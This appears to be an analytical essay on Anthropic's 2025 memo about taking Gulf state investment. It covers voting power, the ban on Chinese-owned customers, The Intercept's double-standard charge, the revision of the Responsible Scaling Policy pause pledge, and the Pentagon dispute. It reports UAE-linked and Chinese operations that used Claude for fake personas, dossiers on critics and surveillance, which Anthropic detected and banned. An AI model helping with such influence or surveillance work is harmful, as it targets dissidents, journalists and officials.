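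War then increased the danger to all data centres in the region. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already targeted.

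Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. Four expected a network of data centres around the country instead of one ten-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

The attacks give any company a reason to stay out of the Gulf, whatever it thinks of the governments there. Anthropic's absence since February 2026 is therefore poor evidence that it was acting on principle. Its absence in the seven months before the war is slightly better evidence, but Anthropic gave up very little by staying out then, because Stargate UAE was still under construction. Even the 200 megawatts due in 2026 are less than half of what Nscale is to provide in West Virginia.

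Amodei claimed that most rivals were willing to do five-gigawatt training runs in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The same figures show that Abu Dhabi would have only a twenty-fifth of that power by the end of 2026, so no rival could have done such a run there by then, even if they were willing. Anthropic therefore did not yet face the disadvantage that Amodei used to justify seeking Gulf money, at least in this form.

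Anthropic's restraint would put it at a greater disadvantage if local opposition delayed its American sites while OpenAI trained its best models in a finished and well-defended Abu Dhabi complex. Nothing like that had happened by December 2026.

### Votes, directors and investors' rights

Neither Gulf fund can outvote Anthropic's founders, and neither is known to have a representative on the board. The listing documents explain why ordinary shareholders have so little power.

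The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public purpose, elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as an "independent body of financially disinterested trustees", meaning that the trustees don't profit from the company's shares. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. Shareholders have no part in choosing trustees. The Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, the month MGX co-led Series G.

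Shareholders elect the other three directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote, and ordinary shareholders hold the other 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

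The size of MGX's vote follows from the size of its stake. Amazon and Google own about 28% of Anthropic's 13.39 billion shares, and theirs carry no general vote. That leaves at most 9.6 billion voting shares. If MGX owns the minimum of 206 million, it has:

206 million ÷ 9.6 billion × 49.9% ≈ 1.1% of the vote

The true figure is a little higher, because some other shares also lack votes. If Mubadala's company ATIC kept the shares it bought from FTX, and those shares now carry votes, Abu Dhabi controls about 2.6%.

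MGX's small holding could matter in two situations. First, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders, who then decide the outcome. Second, the special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. MGX's share of the general vote would then roughly double, though the Trust would still choose most of the board.

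However, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. In practice, keeping Gulf investors from gaining influence depends heavily on the seven founders, who own many shares themselves. The voting rules stop an investor from forcing a decision on them, but they could still choose to do what an investor wants.

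Investors can negotiate for more than votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement among the 33 documents filed with the prospectus. Investors' rights agreements usually entitle large private investors to financial information and help with selling their shares, which is compatible with a purely financial investment. Investors can also negotiate further terms in private letters. It is not public whether QIA or MGX has such a letter, or whether Anthropic's refusal to grant leverage appears in any contract.

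Anthropic's suppliers have far more obvious leverage than the Gulf funds do. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo. Other suppliers' contracts specify which chip deliveries release money and what happens if Anthropic misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, if the memo's standard had applied to all of Anthropic's investors, it would have excluded several of the largest.

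Some of these suppliers have interests in the Gulf too. Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in the private sale in November 2026, and it sells the chips for the Abu Dhabi campus. If Anthropic ever softened its views on Gulf chips to please a shareholder, that shareholder might well be Nvidia, an American company, because it would lose more from strict export controls than MGX would.

### Customers in the Gulf

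Anthropic offers Claude in the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, but it is not known to have published sales figures for the region or to have named a Gulf government as a customer. There is therefore little evidence for or against Amodei's view that sales there would be a "pure positive".

OpenAI is better placed to supply the Emirati state. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress there on both AI adoption and infrastructure. An Emirati ministry that wants an American model has an obvious supplier in OpenAI, and a company that builds nothing in the country may find it harder to compete.

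A ministry could also get Claude through Amazon or Google, which resell Anthropic's models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic may see less of what such a customer does with Claude than it would if it sold access directly. That would make it harder to enforce its usage policy, which forbids uses such as tracking dissidents or censoring speech for a government.

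One case from before the memo shows what enforcement can look like. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial operation that used Claude to run about a hundred fake social media personas for several clients. Some of the posts promoted the UAE as a place to do business. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled the work of states but did not establish who had paid for them. It had not raised money from a Gulf fund at that time.

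Since the memo, Anthropic is not publicly known to have cut off a Gulf government, and no Gulf government is publicly known to have misused Claude. Anthropic may have no Gulf government customers, those customers may have followed the rules, or Anthropic may not have noticed or disclosed a violation. The policy would face a hard test if the customer breaking the rules belonged to the same government as MGX or QIA.

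### Looking for soft power

Soft power leaves little evidence, because executives may drop a plan before any investor objects. Amodei promised only to hold firm if investors asked, so Anthropic would not break that promise by dropping a plan before they did.

Outsiders can look for indirect signs that the limits did not hold. Anthropic might keep speaking out about chip exports to China, whose government has no known stake in the company, but say less about exports to the Gulf. It might write exceptions for Gulf owners into its rules, or speak more warmly of Gulf governments shortly before it needs money.

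There is partial evidence of the first sign. Anthropic had warned Washington about data centres in the Middle East in March and April 2025. In November 2025, two months after QIA invested, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Anthropic is not known to have objected in public, although it kept campaigning against chip sales to China.

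But Anthropic had become less outspoken before QIA invested. Its response to the much larger Gulf deals of May 2025 was muted, and it didn't announce any money from a Gulf fund until almost four months later. It may have been hoping for the money by then, but it also had other reasons to say little. The Trump administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule and was committed to the deals, and Amodei had always considered China the greater danger.

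The silence is only weak evidence that soft power is affecting what Anthropic says about the Gulf, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially gives a 50% probability that soft power is having this effect. Suppose also that Anthropic would stay silent 90% of the time if it were and, for the reasons above, 70% of the time if it weren't. The silence should then raise the observer's probability from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

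Amodei returned to the subject in a long essay published in January 2026. He wrote that some undemocratic countries have large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, and that their governments could seize them and use the AI inside. He was less worried about this than about China. He was willing to repeat this unwelcome point while Anthropic was preparing its Series G, which MGX would co-lead within weeks. But he named no Gulf state and proposed no rule for them, whereas in the spring of 2025 he and his company had asked for specific security conditions on chips in such countries.

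Anthropic has also shown that it will risk angering the US government, which is more powerful than MGX. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its political positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, but that it expected to keep taking such positions. General timidity therefore probably doesn't explain its silence on the Gulf. It may still be wary of attacking the Gulf chip deals in particular, because that would offend both the White House and an investor.

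The memo reached WIRED within three days, but no report of a concession to a Gulf investor had appeared by December 2026. This is some evidence that the limits held, because if Anthropic had openly agreed to something its staff disliked, someone would probably have told a journalist. However, a private conversation between a fund manager and one or two executives is much less likely to leak.

The listing should have weakened whatever soft power the Gulf funds had. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. Added to the $131 billion it already held, that makes roughly $248 billion, against $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. For at least that long, Anthropic can offend any single investor without running short of cash, so a need for money would be a less plausible explanation for continued silence about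 Gulf chips. But its longer-term commitments come to several times its cash, and it may want to raise more before it has paid them.

The Gulf states are still interested in companies like Anthropic. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American firms as Anthropic went public. It is not publicly known whether the delegation met anyone from Anthropic or asked for anything.

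## Anthropic's rules and writings on authoritarian states since the memo

In September 2025, within days of announcing the Qatari fund's first investment, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they were based. Over the next year it argued repeatedly that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. These arguments apply to autocracies in general, but Anthropic's restrictions fall mainly on countries hostile to the United States.

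### The ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve some countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to RTÉ. Some companies from those countries got round the ban by signing up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in such a region. A software firm in Singapore with a 60% Chinese parent would lose access, but one with a 20% Chinese shareholder could normally keep it.

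Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, the law in "authoritarian regions like China" can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, so Claude could end up serving a hostile military. Second, such companies could catch up with American developers through distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. This reason is partly commercial, because a customer that distils Claude may become a competitor.

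The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the figure at several hundred million. A loss of $250 million would have been about 5% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue that August. The loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic was short of computing power and could sell some of the freed capacity to other customers. Still, Anthropic gave up this revenue seven weeks after Amodei had told staff how badly it needed more money, which counts against the view that it always puts its finances ahead of its principles.

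The rule does not apply to the Gulf states, because Anthropic sells Claude there, so even a company that the Emirati government owns outright can be a customer. Yet Anthropic's worry about intelligence services applies at least as well to Abu Dhabi's G42 as to ByteDance. Fortune (2023) describes G42's chair, the national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon, as its controlling shareholder too. If so, the Emirati government hardly needs a law to make G42 cooperate.

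Anthropic ended its announcement by saying that AI companies should ensure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests" and supports democratic values. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) stressed the first aim, describing the rule as a way to stop an American adversary from advancing in AI. Both aims are reasons not to serve Chinese companies, but they can conflict when an autocracy is friendly to the United States.

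### What Anthropic and Amodei wrote in 2026

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, condemns AI-powered repression by any government. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). According to The Decoder, he also advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He suggested that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity.

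Amodei nevertheless worried less about other undemocratic countries than about China, because they don't develop frontier models and most are less repressive. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave China 9 points out of 100 in 2024, the UAE 18 and Qatar 25, and classed all three as "not free". Saudi Arabia scored 8. Amodei's point about repression therefore holds for the UAE and Qatar, the two Gulf states known to have invested in Anthropic, but not for Saudi Arabia, which Anthropic turned away.

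The company's fullest statement, *2028* (2026), followed on 14 May 2026. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the United States does nothing and China catches up. Anthropic wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

The paper explains that AI could make dictatorships more durable because it may replace the many people rulers have always needed to watch and punish the population. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications. The Chinese military is also buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate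 swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Anthropic said it focused on the Chinese Communist Party as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism", since only China and the United States have well-funded laboratories working near the frontier. It said its concern was "any powerful authoritarian political systems" that have access to frontier AI. The paper does not mention the UAE, Qatar or Saudi Arabia.

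One of its recommendations, however, concerns countries like them. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep promoting exports of American AI hardware and models, so that Chinese suppliers would not get a foothold abroad. It did not make this conditional on how the buyer's government treats its people. In March 2025 the company had wanted anti-smuggling agreements in place before risky countries hosted large numbers of American chips. In the new paper, it still asks Washington to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, giving Southeast Asia as its example. In both sets of recommendations, Anthropic's conditions were mostly about keeping the technology from China.

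ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also criticizes the paper, comparing its confidence about China to religious dogma. A reader persuaded by this might want Anthropic to treat authoritarian states consistently by softening its position on China, whereas The Intercept's article implies that it should be harder on Abu Dhabi.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei came closer to a general test. He proposed a coalition that would start with democracies, share chips among its members, and admit other countries that met its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards like those he proposed for the United States, such as closing the loophole that lets officials buy bulk personal data for surveillance. A monarchy could in principle qualify, because the test concerns what a government does with AI.

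Amodei was less clear about countries that fail this test without being hostile. He first wrote that the coalition should deny the AI supply chain to "those outside it", and then that members should deny it to "adversaries". An Emirati government that kept using AI for repression would get no chips under the first wording, but under the second it could keep buying them as long as it stayed friendly. His only example of a country under export controls was China. On 30 November, eleven days after MGX bought shares in the listing, The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that he was again urging Congress to strengthen such controls.

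### The Intercept's criticism

The Intercept published its article on 6 June, three weeks after the policy paper. The reporter, Sam Biddle, argued that Anthropic had a "double standard on authoritarianism" and was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors. The company had recently won a reputation for principle in a dispute with the Pentagon. Biddle objected that the paper, which was about keeping AI from repressive regimes, didn't mention that one of them, Abu Dhabi, owned part of Anthropic.

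He also doubted that the paper was really about repression. He argued that the United States already uses AI for intelligence, war and the policing of ethnic minorities, and that the paper did not condemn these uses in themselves. In his view, AI companies invoke a race with China because it is an effective argument against regulation. This part of his argument applies less well to Anthropic, since Amodei's essays call for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and for more regulation of AI.

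The charge of omission is stronger but needs qualification. Anthropic had named MGX and the Qatari fund in its funding announcements, so it had not hidden them. Disclosing a stake of about 2% would not have changed the paper's evidence about China. It would have mattered more to the paper's advice to increase exports, because G42, one of MGX's founders, was among the foreign companies buying American chips, and readers could reasonably want to know that.

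Anthropic declined to comment for the article, and MGX did not respond. Neither is known to have answered the charge since. By November the Gulf's role was more prominent. Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026) described investors from the region as major players in the listing.

### Where the surveillance claim comes from

In its most serious point, The Intercept uses Bill Marczak's 2020 research to connect MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, to hacking and surveillance. Marczak was following up a December 2019 New York Times investigation into ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE. American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment told the newspaper that the Emirati government used the app to track people's conversations and movements. ToTok's makers denied this. Marczak used company records to connect the app to G42 and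 to businesses around Tahnoon.

The evidence that ToTok was a spying tool comes mainly from the New York Times and its official sources, while the app's link to Tahnoon rests mainly on corporate records. The Wire China also reports that G42 and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, were involved in creating the app.

Xiao had earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati surveillance firm. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack its opponents, in a programme that DarkMatter took over. The targets included the emir of Qatar, whose state now owns shares in Anthropic alongside Abu Dhabi. This is weaker evidence against Tahnoon, because the link to him is the previous job of Xiao, who now works for him.

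All of this happened years before MGX was founded in 2024, and no known report accuses the fund itself of spying. But its chairman is also responsible for national security, so it is hard to treat MGX as an ordinary investor that happens to be Emirati.

### An Emirati operation that used Claude

Three months after The Intercept's article, Anthropic accused Emirati officials of misusing its model. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE has banned, and links it "with high confidence" to UAE government officials.

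One person ran the operation through Claude, with standing instructions to work towards dismantling the Brotherhood worldwide. It had several parts:

- about 300 fake social media accounts, whose supposed independence the operators considered their greatest asset;
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports written for the state;
- speeches for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses, with instructions to leave out the UAE;
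- files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan's civil war.

Anthropic could not confirm that the speeches or files reached their intended audiences. It banned the account and shared what it had learned with other companies. Sergie (2026) reported the case for Semafor's Gulf readers in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood*.

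The memo said Anthropic should sell Claude in the Gulf only if it enforced its usage policy there, and in this case it enforced the policy against people it tied to an investor's government. The network was running a campaign on 4 June 2026, a week after MGX joined Series H. Anthropic published the accusation two months before its listing, when it had good reason to keep large investors happy. This is evidence that Gulf investors don't have soft power over Anthropic, and it is stronger than the contrary evidence from the company's silence about Gulf chip deals. If Anthropic had been afraid of offending Abu Dhabi, it could have banned the account quietly or left out the country's name.

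Anthropic also banned a commercial surveillance platform in June. Its operator was using Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, group and political loyalty, and wrote its briefings in the style of Arabic government reports. Anthropic thought the customers were probably in the Gulf but did not name a government.

The same report contains more cases involving the Chinese state, and some are more serious. One Chinese office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of religious affairs investigations a month. Another operation tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria and picked out people who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic's stricter treatment of China has some basis in how people there have used Claude. But it bars Chinese-owned companies that have done nothing wrong, while Emirati state companies remain eligible even after Anthropic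 caught Emirati officials misusing Claude.

### Does one standard explain the difference?

| | China | UAE and Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies under its control buy Claude? | No, wherever they are based | Yes |
| Do its state funds own Anthropic shares? | None known | Yes |
| Has Anthropic opposed chip sales there since the memo? | Repeatedly | Not known to have done so |
| Has Anthropic banned accounts it linked to the state? | Yes | Yes for the UAE; none known for Qatar |
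| Does the May 2026 paper discuss it? | Throughout | No |

Anthropic's defenders can correctly say that a small passive stake is different from majority ownership, and the 50% threshold fits what Amodei wrote in the memo. A customer with a 2% Chinese shareholder can still use Claude, just as Anthropic can have a 2% Emirati shareholder without being under Abu Dhabi's control. The same argument would apply to any government. If control were the only concern, Anthropic could sell 2% of itself to China's sovereign wealth fund, but it would almost certainly refuse, even if Washington allowed the sale. It also excluded Saudi money in 2024, when the whole stake on offer was under 8%.

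Another defence, which follows from the memo, is that owning shares doesn't give an investor access to a model. This answers critics who contrast MGX's shares with the ban on Chinese customers. But the Gulf states can have both shares and access. The fairer comparison is between a Chinese state company and an Emirati one that both want to buy access to Claude, and the distinction between shares and access doesn't justify treating those two differently.

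The reason that best separates the two is that the UAE and Qatar are American partners. This reason concerns rivalry with the United States and has little to do with how they treat their citizens. According to Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*, the Biden administration largely arranged Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 to push out Chinese investors. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the CIA sent an officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted with American technology, and that he ended up helping the Emiratis address Washington's worries about their links to China. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee still noted that American intelligence agencies had warned about G42 and Xiao.

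Anthropic has sometimes explained its position in the same terms. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty as saying that the AI supply chain should be on American soil "in order to maintain America's lead". That reason would count against a data centre in France as well as one in Abu Dhabi.

Vietnam can distinguish the two explanations, because a rule against authoritarian control would exclude its state companies and a rule against America's rivals would not. Like China, Vietnam is a one-party communist state, and Freedom House gave it 19 points in 2024, one more than the UAE. But it is not an American adversary, and Anthropic sells Claude there.

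China's strength is a better reason for treating it differently, and one that does concern authoritarianism. A repressive government that can build frontier models threatens more people than one that has to rent them, and no American company can stop it by closing its account. Someone who cared only about preventing AI-powered tyranny could sensibly concentrate on China and take money from Qatar. But this reason only supports more caution toward China. It does not explain why Anthropic bars even small Chinese-owned businesses while it serves companies owned by the Emirati state.

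Anthropic's policy makes more sense as an alliance with friendly autocracies against a more dangerous one. Democracies made many such alliances during the Cold War, and some were probably justified. Anthropic could defend this openly, but it would have to stop describing the divide as one between democracies and authoritarian regimes. Alternatively, it could apply the standard from Amodei's June essay and judge each government by what it does with AI. It would then have to hold the UAE responsible for the operation that Anthropic exposed in September, for which the bans are the only consequence it is known to have imposed.

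## What the reversal shows about Anthropic's safety commitments

Some critics of the memo worry more about what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model than about the Gulf. Amodei disliked enriching dictators but was prepared to do it so that his company could keep up with competitors. Keeping a promise to stop training a model, or not to release it, could cost Anthropic far more than turning away a few investors. These critics infer that if competition overrode the objection to Gulf money, it would override that promise too.

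Tangermann wrote in July 2025 that AI companies were abandoning their ethics in the race for funding. Seven months later, after Anthropic rewrote its most important safety promise, writers argued about the company's promises more directly.

### The promise to pause

The promise came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original version set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In a March 2025 *CEO Speaker Series* interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that rivals had followed with their own policies within months and that, so far, "our commitments have held up pretty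 well".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to stop even if competitors did not. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders judge both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Version 3.4, dated July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

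According to GovAI, the company's main justification was that a developer who slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals. Amodei had reasoned the same way about investment from Gulf states.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the change a reversal of Anthropic's commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He asks whether Anthropic broke promises and whether it benefited from people who had acted on them. An employee who joined because of the pause pledge, for instance, can't easily take back years of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, was harsher. He wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A reader of Mowshowitz's post reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called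 the policy empty in advance.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the change, rejects the accusation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his own views, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. One such reader commented on the post, quoting an older description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

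Karnofsky is right that an escape clause existed, so Anthropic did not break the policy by revising it. But a pause pledge reassures people mainly because it covers times when stopping is hard, which is usually when rivals are not stopping. If the clause applied then, the pledge was much weaker than many readers supposed.

Since the revision, Anthropic's policy no longer promises to stop training when a rival is close behind, so critics don't need the memo to predict that it might continue. The memo is still relevant to whether Anthropic would keep its remaining promises, such as delaying when it is ahead, and whether it would be honest with itself and others about a dangerous model.

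### How a pause differs from Gulf money

Anthropic had not published a policy on investors, so Amodei could change course with a Slack message. The Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, is a public document with version numbers and a changelog. Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has also required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. GovAI lists that law among the regulations that build on policies like Anthropic's.

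Publishing a safety policy protects the public much better against secret breaches than against open changes that weaken it. If Anthropic secretly ignored its policy, it would risk penalties as well as embarrassment. But SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic revised its policy four more times in the four and a half months after version 3.0.

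The harms are also very different. When a Gulf fund profits from Anthropic's shares, a rich government gets somewhat richer, and Anthropic takes no part in what that government does with the money. If Anthropic released a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, it would be supplying the means itself. Many people tolerate the first kind of harm but would never commit the second, such as drivers who buy petrol that earns royalties for a dictator but would refuse to sell him poison gas.

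That comparison favours Anthropic, but the temptation to break a safety commitment would also be greater. Without the Gulf funds, Anthropic would probably have sold some of its shares at a slightly lower price. If it stopped work on its best model for six months while OpenAI and Google carried on, it could lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier. A company that gives up a small principle for a small gain may or may not give up a large one for a large gain, depending on whether the harm or the gain grows faster.

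In his message to staff, Amodei also openly acknowledged the trade-off. If the company gave in and released a dangerous model, there might never be such a message, because nobody would have to admit to a trade-off. Safety tests often give ambiguous results, so staff under pressure to release a model can read a borderline result as a pass and sincerely believe they have followed the policy.

The memo is weak evidence that the executive who wrote it was not fooling himself about his plan. He named its drawbacks, even if only to staff, and an executive who does that is probably less likely to fool himself than one who finds none.

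### "Rivals will do it anyway"

The two cases are most alike in the argument for going ahead. With a few words changed, Amodei's argument from the failed rule would become an argument against pausing. Fudan University summarises a report that reasons this way. According to the report, a laboratory that stopped alone would lose ground technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. The report therefore proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together and verify that the others have stopped.

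However, one company's restraint can still be worth a good deal when the harm is a catastrophe. Suppose three companies are each about to release a model with a 5% chance of causing one, and that these chances are independent. The numbers are invented. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

if all three release: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

if one holds back: 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

The company that holds back removes about 4.5 percentage points of risk, nearly a third of the total, although both its rivals went ahead.

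Anthropic's defenders would add that a company at the frontier can make its rivals safer, for instance by publishing research or setting standards that they copy. In the example, Anthropic's presence would have to cut each rival's risk from 5% to about 2.5% for releasing its own model to do no net harm. If its own model carried a risk of only 2%, cutting each rival's to about 4% would be enough. Anthropic might have that much influence, but outsiders can't measure it, and the company has an interest in believing it does.

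The result also assumes that the three models' risks are independent. If the models shared the same hidden flaw, so that either all of them would cause a catastrophe or none would, the risk would be 5% whether or not Anthropic took part. A pause by one company would then achieve nothing, and the argument from rivals would be correct. How much good a lone pause does therefore depends on how AI systems fail, a technical question that had no counterpart in the decision about Gulf money.

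### How much the memo should change anyone's mind

A small calculation shows what the critics and defenders disagree about. Let "yield" mean that Anthropic would train or release a model it believed to be dangerous because rivals were about to do the same. An observer starts out undecided, giving this a probability of 50%. The observer then learns that Anthropic reversed its practice and sought Gulf money, and has to make two guesses:

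- how likely the reversal was if Anthropic is a company that would yield;
- how likely it was if Anthropic is a company that would not.

Suppose the answers are 0.9 and 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

If the second answer is 0.3 instead, the result is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%.

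| Chance of the reversal if Anthropic would not yield | Observer's new probability that it would |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 75% |

Both sides can accept 0.9, since a company willing to release a dangerous model under pressure would be very unlikely to refuse Qatari investment. They disagree about how likely a company that would keep its most serious promises would be to take Gulf money.

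A defender would put the probability of a scrupulous company making the same reversal at 0.6 or higher. Anthropic had no published rule against Gulf shareholders, Abu Dhabi had owned some of its shares since 2024, and Amodei thought he could take the money without giving anyone control. At 0.9, the reversal would not be evidence either way, because both kinds of company would be equally likely to make it.

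A critic who says 0.3 is judging Anthropic's reasoning as well as its decision. The critic expects a company with firm commitments to be warier of making a moral compromise because competitors do, since that argument could excuse almost anything. Evidence that Anthropic could have managed without the Gulf funds somewhat strengthens the critic's case, because the company gave up its objection for a modest benefit. But the objection may have been weak, in which case dropping it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat promises it takes more seriously.

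The figure of 0.6 fits the record better because there is little sign that Anthropic ever had a general ban on Gulf money to abandon. Someone who starts at 50% should then move to about 60%, a real change but a much smaller one than the word "reversal" suggests.

The result also depends on where an observer starts. With the same guesses, a trusting observer who began at 20% would rise only to 27%, and a suspicious one who began at 80% would rise to 86%. After reading the memo, they would still disagree almost as much as before.

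It would also be a mistake to judge Anthropic's safety commitments by the memo alone. Anthropic has made other choices under pressure, including its costly ban on Chinese-owned customers, and in the best-known of them it did not give in.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, the month of the memo, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

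In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The government did more than cancel a contract. According to MeriTalk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to sever ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth soon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label treats a supplier as a threat to the security of government systems. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

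OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told employees the deal was "safety theater", according to The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026).

The Department of War had sent Anthropic two letters, each relying on a different law, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, from an American law firm, explains this division. Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington sets out the two statutes (Anthropic, 2026).

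| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Court | Judge Rita Lin, federal district court | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Spring 2026 | Label blocked for the time being, 26 March | Request to pause the label denied, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Label unlawful, 27 August | Label upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |
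| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending on 20 November |

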